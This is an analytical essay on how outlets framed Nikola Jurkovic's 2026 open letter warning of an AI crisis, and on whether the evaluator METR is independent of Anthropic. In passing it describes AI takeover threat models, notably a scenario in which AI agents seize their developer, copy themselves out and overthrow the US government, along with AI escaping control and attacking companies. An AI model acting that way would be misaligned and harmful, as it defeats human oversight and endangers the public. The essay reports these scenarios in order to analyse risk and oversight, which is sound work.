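# How the press framed Nikola Jurkovic's Thanksgiving 2026 warning of an AI crisis in 2027

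## What did Nikola Jurkovic's Thanksgiving letter say?

On Thanksgiving Day, 26 November 2026, the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic posted "A Warning About AI to My Loved Ones", an open letter to family and friends, on X. He wrote that AI could cause a worldwide crisis in 2027, gave rough odds that humanity would lose its future by the end of 2030, and advised people to keep some food, water and cash at home. The post had 809,000 views by the next day, according to *ਏਆਈ ਹੋ ਰਿਹਾ ਬੇਕਾਬੂ!* (2026), a report in the Punjabi-language daily Punjabi Jagran.

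Within two days, outlets in India, Pakistan and Russia had reported on the letter, and Breitbart, a right-wing American site, covered it too. Their accounts of the letter and its author were rather different. Communication scholars call it framing when an outlet selects and emphasizes parts of a story to encourage a particular reading of it. Whether an outlet framed this letter fairly depends on what Jurkovic wrote, how confident he was, and whether he wrote for himself or for his employer.

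### Jurkovic and METR

Jurkovic works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's best-known measurement is the "time horizon". A METR staff member explained on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the organisation rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need to do it. METR gives an AI agent tasks of many different lengths and finds the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour time horizon therefore has a 50% chance of finishing a task that would take an expert two hours. METR also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, which mattered to the Hindi newspapers. Breitbart was more interested in METR's supposed allegiances.

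Much of Jurkovic's own forecasting starts from this measurement. In *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, Jurkovic (2025) called it the main metric he looked at. By his count, the time horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, but every four months since 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year, and at the second, eightfold. He then asked what would follow if one "irresponsibly extrapolated" both rates to 2030.

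Jurkovic studied at Harvard, as Punjabi Jagran reported, and organised student groups on AI safety. As a first-year student, by his own account, he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most mental work, in about twenty years. By his final year he expected it in three, and he later raised his estimate to five.

Jurkovic (2026) shortened his forecast again in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 13 November 2026. He put his median date for superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything) at "perhaps" early 2028 if nobody intervened to slow development. His main evidence was a METR assessment of how far AI had automated research and development inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He also cited a comparison by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with *AI 2027*, a widely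 read scenario of very fast progress. According to Greenblatt, AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had projected for March 2027. Jurkovic concluded that if the leading company failed to solve alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend) in time, avoiding catastrophe would often require a pause, or something near it, within six to twelve months.

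The letter followed thirteen days later and was written for a different audience. Jurkovic had already put the same view to colleagues, at greater length and with more technical argument.

### From hacked companies to two weeks of food

Jurkovic told his family that this was the first Thanksgiving when he was not sure they would all live to the next one. RT (2026), the Russian state broadcaster, put a Spanish version of that line in its headline. The line is the most emotional one that anyone quoted from the letter. It is also a weak claim if taken literally, because a person can be "not sure" of something and still think it very likely.

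In *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, a report for the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, Faisal (2026) writes that Jurkovic pointed to incidents earlier in the year in which hackers had reportedly used AI systems against several companies. Jurkovic said the damage so far was mostly financial, but that 2027 could be worse and might include mass casualties. Punjabi Jagran described the same incidents as break-ins by AI itself. The difference matters because criminals with a new tool are a more familiar problem than software that attacks a company without orders. Jurkovic's other writing suggests that he had at least one case of the more alarming kind in mind. In online comments, he referred to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gave even odds that by 1 July 2027 there would be another such episode, in which a real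 company lost days of work defending itself against an AI agent or a swarm of them.

Jurkovic named three dangers as the gravest. An AI system could escape human control and break into critical infrastructure. People with bad intentions could use AI to help build biological weapons. Political and business leaders could hand too many of their decisions to machines. Only the first danger requires an AI system that acts against its operators. The second requires a human attacker, and the third could happen simply because leaders find delegation convenient.

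Jurkovic thought AI might overtake even the cleverest people as soon as 2027. If governments agreed no strict international rules, he wrote, it could go on improving itself until people lost control of the process. Researchers call the mechanism recursive self-improvement. AI does the work of AI researchers and produces a better AI, which does the same work faster.

Even if humanity escaped the worst, Jurkovic predicted, most of today's jobs could disappear within ten years, leaving a majority of the world out of work. Plans for education, a career or starting a family could become unworkable within one to five years. These predictions were perhaps the most concrete part of the letter for relatives with no particular interest in AI, and they did not depend on anyone losing control of AI.

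Jurkovic wanted strict international rules to slow the race between developers and give the world time to assess the risks. He urged readers to press their political representatives about this. According to RT, he also said that computer scientists, engineers, economists and philosophers should devote their careers to AI safety. In his comments, he had similarly told other researchers that it was an especially good time to write to clever friends in other fields and ask them to switch.

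This programme is in some tension with his advice to specialists. In the LessWrong post, Jurkovic had argued that the most promising routes for people without technical skills were putting pressure on AI companies and lobbying in California for a law or executive order. He included lobbying in Washington only if a much worse incident happened first, and he did not list international rules. The most likely explanation is that the post was about what could work within a year and the letter was about what the world needs. Even so, a relative who followed the letter's advice to the end would be working on something Jurkovic thought was slow.

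The letter's last piece of advice was to keep about two weeks' worth of food and water at home, and some cash in case online banking stopped working. These are ordinary precautions against a power cut or a large cyberattack, which were among the nearer and milder dangers Jurkovic feared. They would do little against a hostile superintelligence. In the comments, he gave a 5% chance that by 1 July 2027 a country not at war would lose its electrical grid for more than a day, with more than ten million people affected. He gave a 60% chance of a cyberattack costlier than NotPetya, the 2017 attack that did about $10 billion of damage, and a 10% chance of one ten times as costly.

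### The odds and their conditions

In the letter's best-known estimate, as Faisal quotes it, Jurkovic wrote that absent "a substantial deliberate slowdown of frontier AI development", he thought the chance "that humanity is destroyed or disempowered before the end of 2030" was comparable to "that of a coin toss". Frontier AI means the most capable systems in existence at a given time.

"Destroyed or disempowered" covers two outcomes, and disempowerment, a lasting loss of human control over the future, could happen without anyone dying. Neither Faisal's account nor RT's includes a separate figure from Jurkovic for extinction. "Similar to" a coin toss could also mean somewhat more or less than 50%.

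The opening condition means the figure applies only if nobody deliberately slows AI development by a substantial amount. The overall risk also depends on the chance of such a slowdown, *s*, and the risk that remains if it happens, *r*. It equals 0.5 × (1 − *s*) + *r* × *s*. Jurkovic thought a sane global agreement on AI was plausible and put its chance above 20%, which gives a rough idea of *s*. If *s* is 20% and we generously assume that a slowdown removes all of the danger, the overall risk is 40%. If *s* is 50% and the remaining risk is 10%, it is 30%. These are illustrations, not Jurkovic's figures, but in both cases "50% by 2030" without the condition overstates his view, though the overall risk is probably still high enough to worry people.

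The other estimate, which Faisal paraphrases, concerns the holidays at the end of 2027. Jurkovic saw a 5 to 20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate them, because AI had slipped out of human control and seized power or because something had severely disrupted everyday life. Faisal attaches no slowdown condition to this estimate. It is the one relevant to the line about living to see another Thanksgiving.

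Together, the two estimates place most of the danger after 2027. Even if the 2027 risk were 20% and consisted entirely of takeover, about 30 of the 50 percentage points in the coin-toss estimate for 2030 would still fall between 2028 and 2030. A crisis in 2027 and the loss of humanity's future by 2030 are separate forecasts, and Jurkovic was much less confident of the first.

Jurkovic warned that 2027 could bring an event "much more disruptive than COVID". Neither Faisal nor RT reports odds for this claim on its own. He was comparing disruption rather than deaths, and a cyberattack that shut down banks and power for weeks might well disrupt life more than COVID while killing far fewer people. He was far more cautious about deaths. In the comments, he put at 1% the chance that by July 2027 a biological weapon made with substantial help from AI would begin to spread and eventually kill more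 people than COVID did. He added that this was hard to estimate and that he was aiming only for the right order of magnitude.

Jurkovic wrote the letter in a personal capacity, not on behalf of METR. He addressed it to his relatives in the first person and posted it on his own account, and Faisal reports that he presented the numbers as personal assessments rather than established probabilities. Neither Faisal's account nor RT's suggests that METR endorsed them. His job is still relevant to how much weight the numbers deserve, since he works among people who measure AI systems. But METR measures what AI can do now, and his even odds for 2030 also depend on judgements about how companies and governments will behave and whether alignment will succeed.

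Faisal adds the caveat that Jurkovic has "previously" acknowledged seeing higher risks than many of his peers do. This means Jurkovic acknowledged it before the letter, not in it, and Faisal does not say where. Relatives who read only the letter may therefore never have learned that Jurkovic was more worried than many others in his field.

### The letter as a frame

The usual starting point for work on news framing is a 1993 article by the political communication scholar Robert Entman, "Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm". In Entman's account, a writer frames a subject by selecting certain aspects of it and making them easier to notice and remember. A frame can define a problem, name its causes, pass moral judgement and propose remedies, though it need not do all four. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news, which presented foreign civil wars as a problem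 caused by communist rebels, condemned the rebels as godless aggressors, and recommended American support for the other side. What a writer leaves out matters as much as what they include.

Jurkovic's letter had already framed the issue before the press covered it. It defines the main problem as a loss of human control, with misuse and job losses as secondary concerns. Another writer could have used the same hacking incidents to write about corporate security. The letter attributes the problem to a race between developers without strict global rules to restrain them; neither Faisal nor RT reports that Jurkovic blamed a particular company. Moral judgement is the weakest of the four elements, and comes mostly from the suggestion that leaders might give away decisions they ought to keep, and from the choice to address loved ones, which makes the subject a matter of care as well as policy. The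 remedies range from international measures such as treaties to household ones such as tinned food.

RT's article accurately reports the letter's call for international rules and its coin-toss odds, including the condition attached to them. But the editors changed the frame by putting the advice about food, water and cash directly under the headline. A reader who stopped there would have thought the letter was about surviving a disaster, although most of Jurkovic's proposals were meant to prevent it.

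### The warnings of autumn 2026

Reporters had already covered similar warnings before the letter appeared. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of work at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later, when the post had 24.1 million views, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it and collected similar warnings from nine experts. One of Coxon's former colleagues then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The same month a United Nations scientific panel published a brief on the risk of AI escaping human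 control.

In October around 400 scientists called for an international oversight body, and the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving went further than most in an essay for *Time*. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gave "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI systems smarter than humans. Irving was estimating deaths, and the quoted sentence sets no date, while Jurkovic's similar figure covers a wider range of outcomes in a much shorter time. Faisal also cites the 10% chance that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given for AI killing all humans within a decade. The three were not estimating quite the same event, so their percentages don't show who is most alarmed.

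METR's report on Anthropic came out in November, and forecasts with shorter timelines followed. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, gave three days of public talks and a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described a scenario, summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), in which a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built it, copies itself out, takes over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrows the US government. Christiano thought this could plausibly happen within six to twelve months, but stressed that the timing was very uncertain.

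In *Quickly, There's No Time*, an 18 November survey of these forecasts, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the shift towards shorter timelines was in the right direction but worried that some people were overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Mowshowitz considered it realistic, "although unlikely", that humanity would lose control of its future during 2027, or that life would become seriously disrupted. Eight days later, Jurkovic gave much the same pair of outcomes a 5 to 20% chance.

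## How did Breitbart present the letter and its author?

Breitbart published Lucas Nolan's article about the letter on 27 November 2026, the day after Thanksgiving. Nolan reports Jurkovic's main claims accurately. He also describes Jurkovic's employer in a way that encourages readers to distrust anyone who works there.

### The headline, the photograph and the opening

In the letter, Jurkovic worried about his relatives and about humanity as a whole. Breitbart's headline turns a remark to his family into a warning about "Americans". Unlike strangers reading the headline, his family and friends can call him and ask how worried he is. The headline also makes the danger sound national, although Jurkovic feared a worldwide crisis and asked for international rules. An American site has an obvious reason to address Americans, and Jurkovic did post the letter where anyone could read it. Still, a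 reader who saw only the headline would picture a public announcement to the country rather than a letter home.

The photograph shows Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Neither man wrote the letter, and Jurkovic works for neither company. The choice may be innocent, since editors like to illustrate AI stories with familiar faces and few readers would recognise a METR researcher. But Entman counts identifying a cause among the functions of a frame. Jurkovic blamed a race between developers, and the photograph associates that race with Amodei and Altman.

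Breitbart tagged the article with topics including Anthropic, Effective Altruism and METR. A reader who clicks one of these tags will find more stories about the people and groups that Breitbart associates with Jurkovic, but not necessarily any about biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Nolan opens with stockpiling, which Jurkovic had left until last. RT's editors made a similar choice. The choice is understandable, since a safety researcher telling his family to store food is more striking news than another call for international rules. But it means readers first judge how bad Jurkovic expects things to get by the letter's most modest advice.

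### Three phrases about METR

Nolan calls METR "Anthropic-aligned", writes that it "claims to test" AI systems, and adds that it is "better known for" its "zealotry" about effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. EA has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety work.

"Anthropic-aligned" is the vaguest of the three. Two organisations can be aligned because one pays the other, because their staff are friends, or because they agree about something, and these are very different grounds for suspicion. A reader can conclude that a warning from METR's staff probably serves Anthropic without deciding which of these is meant.

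Nolan's phrase "claims to test" is misleading, because METR does test AI systems, including GPT-5. Journalists use "claims" when they can't confirm something or doubt it, so the word casts doubt on whether METR runs tests at all. One can still argue about whether the tests are good or whether METR is independent enough to run them.

Nolan uses "better known for" without saying among whom METR has this reputation. AI researchers mostly know METR for its time-horizon measurements. Regular Breitbart readers may well know it for effective altruism, but if so, Breitbart helped to give it that reputation. A reader who follows the sentence's link for evidence finds Breitbart's own article of 16 September, which had already argued that METR was tied to the movement.

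"Zealotry" is a moral judgement, and it implies that METR's people hold their beliefs too fiercely for evidence to change them. This fits badly with Nolan's report elsewhere in the article that Jurkovic attaches a condition to his main estimate and describes his numbers as personal assessments, though a zealot could hedge too. Nolan also applies the label to METR but uses it to introduce Jurkovic, who was writing in a personal capacity. A reader who doubts the letter because of the label has to assume both that METR is zealous and that Jurkovic shares the zeal.

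Faisal's report for Paktechstan, published a day later, makes a good comparison because some of its sentences are nearly identical to Nolan's. Faisal describes METR as "the nonprofit organisation that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks". The two reports present the letter in much the same way, but they make Jurkovic seem to work in quite different places.

Neither Jurkovic nor METR appears to have replied publicly to the article, but METR had already disclosed some of the facts its critics cite against it. In the newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR added that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

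### Ten weeks of stories about METR

Conservative writers had already settled on most of Nolan's label in September. In an essay published that month, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators, "such as METR", ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would admit such evaluators whatever its rivals did.

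The New York Post responded on 15 September. Barrabi (2026), in *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, told readers that METR's people believed in open borders and traced the group's roots to leading figures in effective altruism. He reminded them that the movement's devotees had once included Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive who went to prison for fraud and had been one of Anthropic's biggest early investors. Readers who learned of effective altruism this way would already associate it with rich people excusing themselves. Barrabi also wrote that METR's staff "purport to be fully independent", which is close to Nolan's "claims to test". But Barrabi was questioning METR's independence, which is open to dispute, while Nolan used the same kind of verb about its testing.

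On 16 September the conservative site Townhall ran its own version of the story, *Dario Amodei Wants His Woke Globalist Friends to Police AI* by Bolt (2026). Breitbart also published the article that Nolan later linked to, which drew on the Post's. The same day a commentator on X, Eagleman (2026), called METR "a far-left Effective Altruism outfit" in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*. Breitbart therefore already had a description of METR when Jurkovic wrote to his family ten weeks later. Nolan may have chosen the label to damage Jurkovic, or he may simply have reused his outlet's usual description and link.

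Anthropic's name was itself contentious for these readers. Early in the year, after an Anthropic co-founder professed loyalty to "the principles of classical liberal democracy", Katie Miller, a former adviser to the Trump administration's DOGE cost-cutting project, cited the remark as evidence of "woke and deeply leftist ideology" in the company's AI, according to Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up*. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took official action against Anthropic, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. Relations later improved enough for the company to make a deal with the administration, which Mowshowitz noted in *AI #170*. But suspicion of the company persisted. On the day Nolan's article appeared, Nash (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that Amodei had written a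 lengthy post denying that he wanted humanity to give up its free will to AI.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The word "aligned" draws on economists' established idea of regulatory capture, in which the firms a regulator is meant to control end up steering it. In his classic 1971 statement of the idea, George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation because rules can keep competitors out. If Anthropic wants regulation for that reason, frightening stories about AI are useful to it, and a safety researcher who asks for strict rules is helping the company whether he means to or not.

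David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has pressed this case against Amodei. In August he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences, which Americans associate with slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026) answered in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In November Amodei published a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *AI #197* as a five-part vision of what AI legislation should include. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture".

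Parts of the plan do fit the charge. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. A rich firm can absorb these costs more easily than a newcomer can, and Anthropic has a head start because it has already adopted some of the measures. It has also spent money on the politics of regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic had announced $20 million for Public First's parent group.

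The other two parts are harder to explain as self-interest. Amodei proposes letting the government block risky training and having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Both rules would bind the leading developer first, since it would have such a model first. Anthropic might still gain if the rules held its rivals back for longer, but a company that only wanted to protect its position could have asked for just the first three measures.

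Bass (2026) took the accusation much further in a post on X on 14 September. Good Ventures, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, held Anthropic shares. Bass said their value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about sixteen months. He argued that the foundation funds METR and journalism that spreads fear of AI. In his account, Anthropic's success therefore funds more alarm, which builds demand for regulation that METR would help carry out. He concluded that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

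That conclusion is stronger than Bass's argument supports. Even if all his figures are right, a grant from a foundation that owns shares in Anthropic creates a weaker conflict of interest than a salary from Anthropic would. METR's backers would grow richer as Anthropic does, but the company could not stop the payments if METR criticised it. This conflict would be a reason to want other evaluators as well.

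A larger problem with Bass's theory is that almost any warning can be made to fit it. He presents Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, as a product of the same system. If both people who stay close to the company and people who leave it confirm the theory, then no warning from anyone in the field could count against it. Bass concedes that AI "might be getting scarier", and his account of the money has no bearing on whether it is.

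Other critics on the right feared instead that partisan experts were presenting themselves as neutral and using the media and government ties to install themselves as overseers of technology. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a report from Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, made this argument by comparing AI safety to earlier work against disinformation. The foundation stressed METR's collaboration with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its funding from the federal government.

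Eagleman feared that METR would be too soft on Anthropic, like auditors who are friends of the bank that hired them. The foundation feared that people like METR's would have too much power over AI companies. Someone could hold both views if they supposed that Anthropic and its overseers would act together against everybody else, but the two fears call for different remedies. The remedy for a watchdog that is too friendly is a more independent one with more authority. Gyges, who writes from outside this conservative campaign, complained that METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. But more authority would make the problem worse if the danger is an unelected class of overseers. The terms "Anthropic-aligned" and "zealotry" appeal to both fears at once without requiring Nolan's readers to notice that they differ.

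Some on the American right did not see AI safety as an Anthropic project. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, co-founded the parent group of Public First. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* covered an AI bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The same issue covered an executive order in which Trump set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models. Republicans who wanted outsiders to test AI systems could find allies in the White House as well as at Anthropic.

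### Dismissal or alarm

Despite his label, Nolan doesn't mock the letter. He relays Jurkovic's three gravest dangers without hostility. He reports the coin-toss estimate for 2030, including the condition that there is no major slowdown, and the 5 to 20% estimate for the end of 2027. He also tells readers that the numbers are Jurkovic's personal assessments. A writer who wanted to make Jurkovic look foolish could have dropped the condition and attacked the cruder prediction that remained.

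Eight days earlier, the technology site Futurism had tried to discredit a similar warning by giving reasons to doubt it. Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, had said in an interview that nearly all humans would become "permanently unemployable". In *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*, Wilkins (2026) said the evidence for mass job losses was dubious. He also pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and partly pays its employees in stock, so Lin stood to gain if investors thought the company's AI was very powerful. Nolan's label gives no evidence against Jurkovic's warning and points to no specific interest behind it. It leaves readers with a bad impression of METR but no particular reason to think Jurkovic is wrong about biological weapons.

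The label probably does discredit the warning for some people, especially those who already associate effective altruism with Bankman-Fried. But judging from the whole article, Breitbart more likely used the letter's alarm while distrusting the people it came from, since the headline and the opening both amplify the warning. The distrust need not weaken the warning, because people often take an admission from inside an industry more seriously than the same words from an opponent. A reader who believes that METR is close to Anthropic could reasonably conclude that even people close to Anthropic are scared.

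Such a reader has less reason to accept the remedy of strict rules and outside evaluators. If METR and Anthropic are allies in search of power, those measures look like the purpose of the warning. But the reader can store two weeks of food and some cash without a regulator, and without trusting METR, Anthropic or the government.

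## Is METR aligned with Anthropic and effective altruism?

The ties that Breitbart alleged in September, following the New York Post, are partly real. METR grew out of the effective altruism movement, and some of its staff are close to people at Anthropic. There is little evidence that METR depends on Anthropic's money or treats the company leniently, as "aligned" could also suggest, but METR does need Anthropic's permission to look inside the company.

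### Checking the September claims

According to the Post's Barrabi, Amodei had found an outside team to regulate AI. But Amodei's essay had named METR only as an example, and METR cannot regulate AI because it has no legal power over any company. The Post's "handpicked" is partly fair, since Anthropic did choose METR for itself, though Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. The idea of using outside evaluators was not Amodei's alone, because Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

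The Post attributed a belief in open borders to METR's people in general, but the Foundation for Freedom Online attributed it only to METR's chief executive. Even if the chief executive does believe in open borders, that is little evidence of what the rest of the staff think, and METR's mission statement deals only with AI. The claim has no bearing on whether METR is close to Anthropic or tests AI systems well.

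Barrabi's description of effective altruists as people who think technology can solve all the world's problems is wrong. Much of the movement's money has gone to malaria nets and other cheap health measures, and its AI safety wing fears that AI might end the world.

Sam Bankman-Fried was an early investor in Anthropic. That investment doesn't connect him to METR, but METR's parent organisation once accepted $1.25 million from his foundation. After his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, the organisation said it would return the money.

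Barrabi was right that METR's roots lie among leading effective altruists. His suggestion that its staff claim full independence is less well supported. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the movement's forum, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". She gave two examples: AI companies let METR use their models for free, and METR was open to donations from some of their employees.

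### Shared beliefs

METR and Anthropic share the belief most relevant here, that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people. METR warns on its website that this could happen even though most people don't want it, and Amodei has built much of Anthropic's public case around similar dangers.

They also share an approach to AI safety. METR prototyped the approach, in which AI companies decide in advance what safeguards they will need as their models become more capable, then test the models to see when those safeguards are due. METR's team published an explanation of these "responsible scaling policies" on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic adopted one. METR now judges Anthropic partly by whether its models have crossed thresholds in such a policy. Because METR helped invent this approach, it probably believes in it and might be slow to notice if the approach were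 mistaken.

Still, Anthropic isn't the only company to take this approach. METR's *Updates* lists a collection of safety policies from Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, among others. Believing that AI is dangerous also doesn't make someone Anthropic's ally. Geoffrey Hinton believes it too, and some of the company's fiercest critics think the danger is a reason for Anthropic to stop building frontier models.

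METR's connection with effective altruism is real but looser than "zealotry" suggests. Its mission statement does not mention the movement. When Barnes discussed METR's finances on the forum, a reader replied that it might not be the right choice for individual effective altruist donors, partly because it seemed well placed to raise money outside the movement. METR's team also changed its mind in response to evidence, which zealots ought to be bad at. The team had not expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research very much, but reported that it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised by how much this evidence had surprised them.

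METR is aligned with Anthropic in the sense that both take the same danger seriously and favour similar ways of managing it, as Breitbart's readers could have learned from METR's website.

### Shared staff and funders

METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano. Christiano had worked with Amodei at OpenAI before Amodei left to start Anthropic. Barnes, who led the team, had also come from OpenAI. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC and took the name METR that December.

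Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses part of the company's board. He left the trust in 2024 when he joined the government. So for part of 2023, the head of METR's parent organisation helped oversee a company that METR's team evaluated. This tie is stronger than most of those in the September coverage, but it ended more than two years before Jurkovic wrote his letter.

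Gyges traces another connection through Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work connected with effective altruism. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR thanked him in some of its early work. Open Philanthropy funded ARC and used to employ several people now prominent at METR, including Ajeya Cotra, who spent years there before joining METR's technical staff.

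People have also moved from Anthropic to METR. One version of METR's website lists Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic, among its technical staff, although another version does not. A former employee can help METR understand what it finds inside the company, but may also have friends there and perhaps own shares in it.

Gyges compares all this with the rules for accountants. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people being audited would normally have to stand aside, and Gyges thinks METR might have to do the same under such rules. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because thousands of accountants have never met a given company's managers, while few people can evaluate a frontier AI system, and most of them learned how at a handful of companies and nonprofits. METR could still do more to reassure outsiders. Gyges suggests hiring an accounting firm to review its conflicts of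 interest in public, which seems worth the cost given the doubts it might settle.

The funders overlap too. METR's supporters include Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which both have roots in effective altruism, and donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The best known of those donors is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, also invested in that round, and his Schmidt Sciences supports METR.

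The day after Breitbart's article, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made the broader charge that Anthropic's allies were backing groups that warn about AI. This is true of only some of METR's backers. METR's list also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the Audacious Project (a funding initiative run from TED, the conference organisation) and the British government's AI Security Institute.

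The best-supported charge against METR concerns shared people and funders. A critic could accurately have said that METR is socially close to Anthropic and has several of the same backers.

### Financial dependence

METR does not take money from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office to help assess the risk of losing control of AI. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The rule was looser when Barnes wrote her post. METR would then accept such donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding.

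The companies do give METR free use of their models. Gyges points out that they sell the same thing to everyone else, and puts its value in the millions. But METR has received access and free use from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic. If the gifts make METR lenient, it should be lenient towards all of these companies, including Anthropic's main rivals.

Bass also argued that many of METR's funders would fail if Anthropic did. This can't be true of the funders in general. Pew and Packard had large endowments decades before Anthropic existed, and the British government doesn't depend on Anthropic to survive. But Bass has a point about some of the money. Gyges reports that METR's recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient's main backers hold Anthropic shares.

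In August METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months. If the RAND money was part of this, it made up about a seventh. METR would notice losing that much, but it would not have to close. The share from funders with some stake in Anthropic is probably higher once Tallinn and Schmidt are counted, though METR's public list of supporters does not show how much each gave.

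METR depends on Anthropic much more for access than for money. It can test public models without permission, but it needs a company's consent to study unreleased models or read internal documents. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial conditions, but it is harder to see how any evaluator could be fully independent operationally while it needs the company's permission to work inside it.

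Anthropic could put pressure on METR without paying it, because an evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism.

### Six evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. The six were about a sixth of METR, if it still had the roughly 35 staff that Gyges counted in September. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that they had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

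The French technology site Clubic emphasised the limits on Anthropic's control, promising in its headline that the company would not be able to silence its guests. Its article, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), reported that METR could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some confidential information first, so a reader who knew only that there was no veto would think METR freer than it is.

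METR published the first large result on 5 November, an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Few outsiders have ever seen as much of a frontier AI company as METR did. According to METR's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff.

The public saw much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the missing parts included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow AI research down.

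METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, but they have to take METR's word for what was redacted. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

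Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions in the report. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted version. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

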